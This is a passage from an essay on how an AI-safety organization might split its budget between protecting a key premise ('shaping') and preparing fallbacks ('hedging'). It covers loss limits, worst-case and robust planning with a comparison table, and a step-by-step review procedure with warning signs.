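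Some losses are also impossible to recover from. The expected loss is the same for an even chance of losing 100 as for a certain loss of 50, but an organization can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Planners can deal with this by limiting the loss they will accept if the premise fails. Keeping it to 60 or less takes about 5.5 units of hedging. In the example where shaping is very effective, the best split then changes from 6.4 units of shaping and 3.6 of hedging to 4.5 and 5.5, and the expected loss rises from 8.3 to 9.2. That increase may be worth accepting to avoid the worst outcomes.

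The limit helps only if a hedge exists. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* gives the example of an investor who fears that the US government will default on its debt. The investor might look for a bet that pays out after a default, but the default would probably ruin anyone who took the other side. If hedging doesn't reduce the loss, *L* stays flat and the percentage rule puts the whole budget into shaping.

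The model also assumes that people can move freely between the two kinds of work. An interpretability researcher may be a poor lobbyist, and a lawyer can't build a probe, so hiring one person with the right skills might help more than reassigning three people without them. If staff in the original example are half as productive at shaping as the planners assumed, the best amount of shaping falls from 2.9 units to 2.6 because each improvement takes more work. The drop is small because some easy improvements are still left to make, but the expected loss rises from 24.4 to about 27.

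Perhaps the model's most serious omission is time. In the model, shaping and hedging are substitutes, but shaping may only postpone a failure. If a hedge takes three years and shaping delays the failure from year two to year four, shaping makes the hedge more valuable, because it would otherwise be ready too late. An organization that expects shaping only to delay a failure should choose its shaping and hedging actions together, and value the delay by what the hedging team can finish in the extra time.

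### Other ways to choose a split

Some planners would rather minimize the worst-case loss than the expected loss. In the model, the worst case is that the premise fails, and only hedging reduces the loss in that case. These planners would therefore put all ten units into hedging, which limits the loss to 48.1. In the original example, this raises the expected loss from 24.4 to 28.9. Where shaping is very effective, the expected loss rises from 8.3 to 28.9, because the organization ignores an easy way to prevent the failure.

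Worst-case planning makes more sense for an organization that has almost no control over whether the premise holds. The outside research group with a floor of 55 percent, for example, would spend nearly everything on hedging under either rule. Worst-case planning also suits planners who have no basis for estimating a probability, although they still have to decide which bad outcomes are plausible enough to count.

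Planners could instead choose a split that does tolerably well across several futures. The table applies this approach to the three versions of the model. The last column shows how far each split can fall short of the best one, to the nearest whole number.

| Shaping : hedging | Shaping has a 40% floor | Shaping has a 10% floor | 40% floor, and hedging weakens shaping | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
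| 0 : 10 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 38.5 | 21 |
| 3 : 7 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 32.0 | 3 |
| 4 : 6 | 24.8 | 9.7 | 31.8 | 1 |
| 5 : 5 | 25.8 | 8.8 | 32.1 | 1 |
| 6 : 4 | 27.5 | 8.4 | 32.8 | 3 |
| 10 : 0 | 40.1 | 10.3 | 40.1 | 16 |

A planner who can't tell which version is right loses little by choosing a split of 4 to 6 or 5 to 5. The numbers in any real plan will be guesses, so picking a moderate split and starting work may be better than arguing for months about whether the floor is 30 or 40 percent.

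However, a split can be robust only against the futures that planners include. All three versions assume that hedging works equally well. If a change of architecture made every fallback useless, plans that spent more on hedging would do worse. Planners should therefore include, for each option, at least one future in which it would do badly.

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* instead recommends attending to worlds where one's work can matter, even if they are a minority. Its author likens hedging to carrying an umbrella when there is a 10 percent chance of rain. The author and a spouse sold their OpenAI shares partly because they thought the shares would probably be worthless in futures where they were still alive to enjoy the money in 2040.

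This advice is often compatible with minimizing expected loss. Suppose a research group thinks there is a 30 percent chance that developers will adopt its monitoring tool, and that adoption would lower the expected loss by 20. Building the tool would then lower the expected loss by 0.3 × 20 = 6, while writing an incident-handling guide would lower it by 3 whether or not developers adopt the tool. The group should build the tool rather than write the guide, although the tool will probably go unused.

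If the group treated the 30 percent chance as a certainty, it would value the tool at 20 and mistakenly choose it over a project worth 10 in every future. A group can also be too quick to declare a future hopeless. If it could persuade developers to adopt the tool, it would be changing the odds, which the essay treats as distinct from hedging. The essay doesn't advise against changing the odds, and its author has joined a protest to stop the AI race.

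### A procedure for reviewing a split

An organization could work through these steps in a day or two, using rough estimates:

1. Write down the premise with its date and threshold, and state the available budget in people, money and computing power.
2. List who could make the premise fail. Estimate the lowest chance of failure that your own shaping could reach, and the lowest that you could reach together with others.
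3. Estimate the loss if the premise fails with no hedges in place. Then estimate how much each hedge would reduce it, leaving out any hedge that the same event would disable.
4. Set aside money for actions that cannot wait, and for enough hedging to keep the loss below any limit you have set.
5. Give the next unit to whichever kind of action would produce the larger percentage cut. Allow for any harm that it does to the other kind, and repeat until you have spent the budget.
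6. Repeat the calculation with a hopeful and a pessimistic set of guesses. Prefer a split that comes close to the best one in each case.
7. Find out what other organizations are spending. If everyone is relying on someone else to protect the premise, propose a joint commitment or ask a funder or government to pay.
8. Check that you have people who can do the work. Include the cost of hiring and training them.
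9. Ask someone who belongs to neither team to challenge the estimates. Record them, and review the split every six months and whenever a signpost appears.

Several errors suggest that a split has gone wrong:

- The budget follows last year's staff list. If the organization has eight interpretability researchers and one policy specialist, and its "best" split is exactly 8 to 1, it has probably worked backwards.
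- The planners count trace monitoring as shaping, so the premise has less protection than the budget suggests.
- A small change in one guess moves nearly all the money from one kind of action to the other. The planners may have forgotten that later units usually achieve less than earlier ones.
- The estimated floor stays the same after a model like Astra. Either the planners expected the decline or they aren't using the evidence.
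- The hedging budget pays for research but not for anyone to install the result. A probe that works in a paper doesn't reduce the loss until somebody connects it to a model in use.
- Spending on shaping keeps rising although the last few units changed nothing. The organization may have reached the limit of what it can control by itself, and should move the money to hedging or to winning the cooperation of others.
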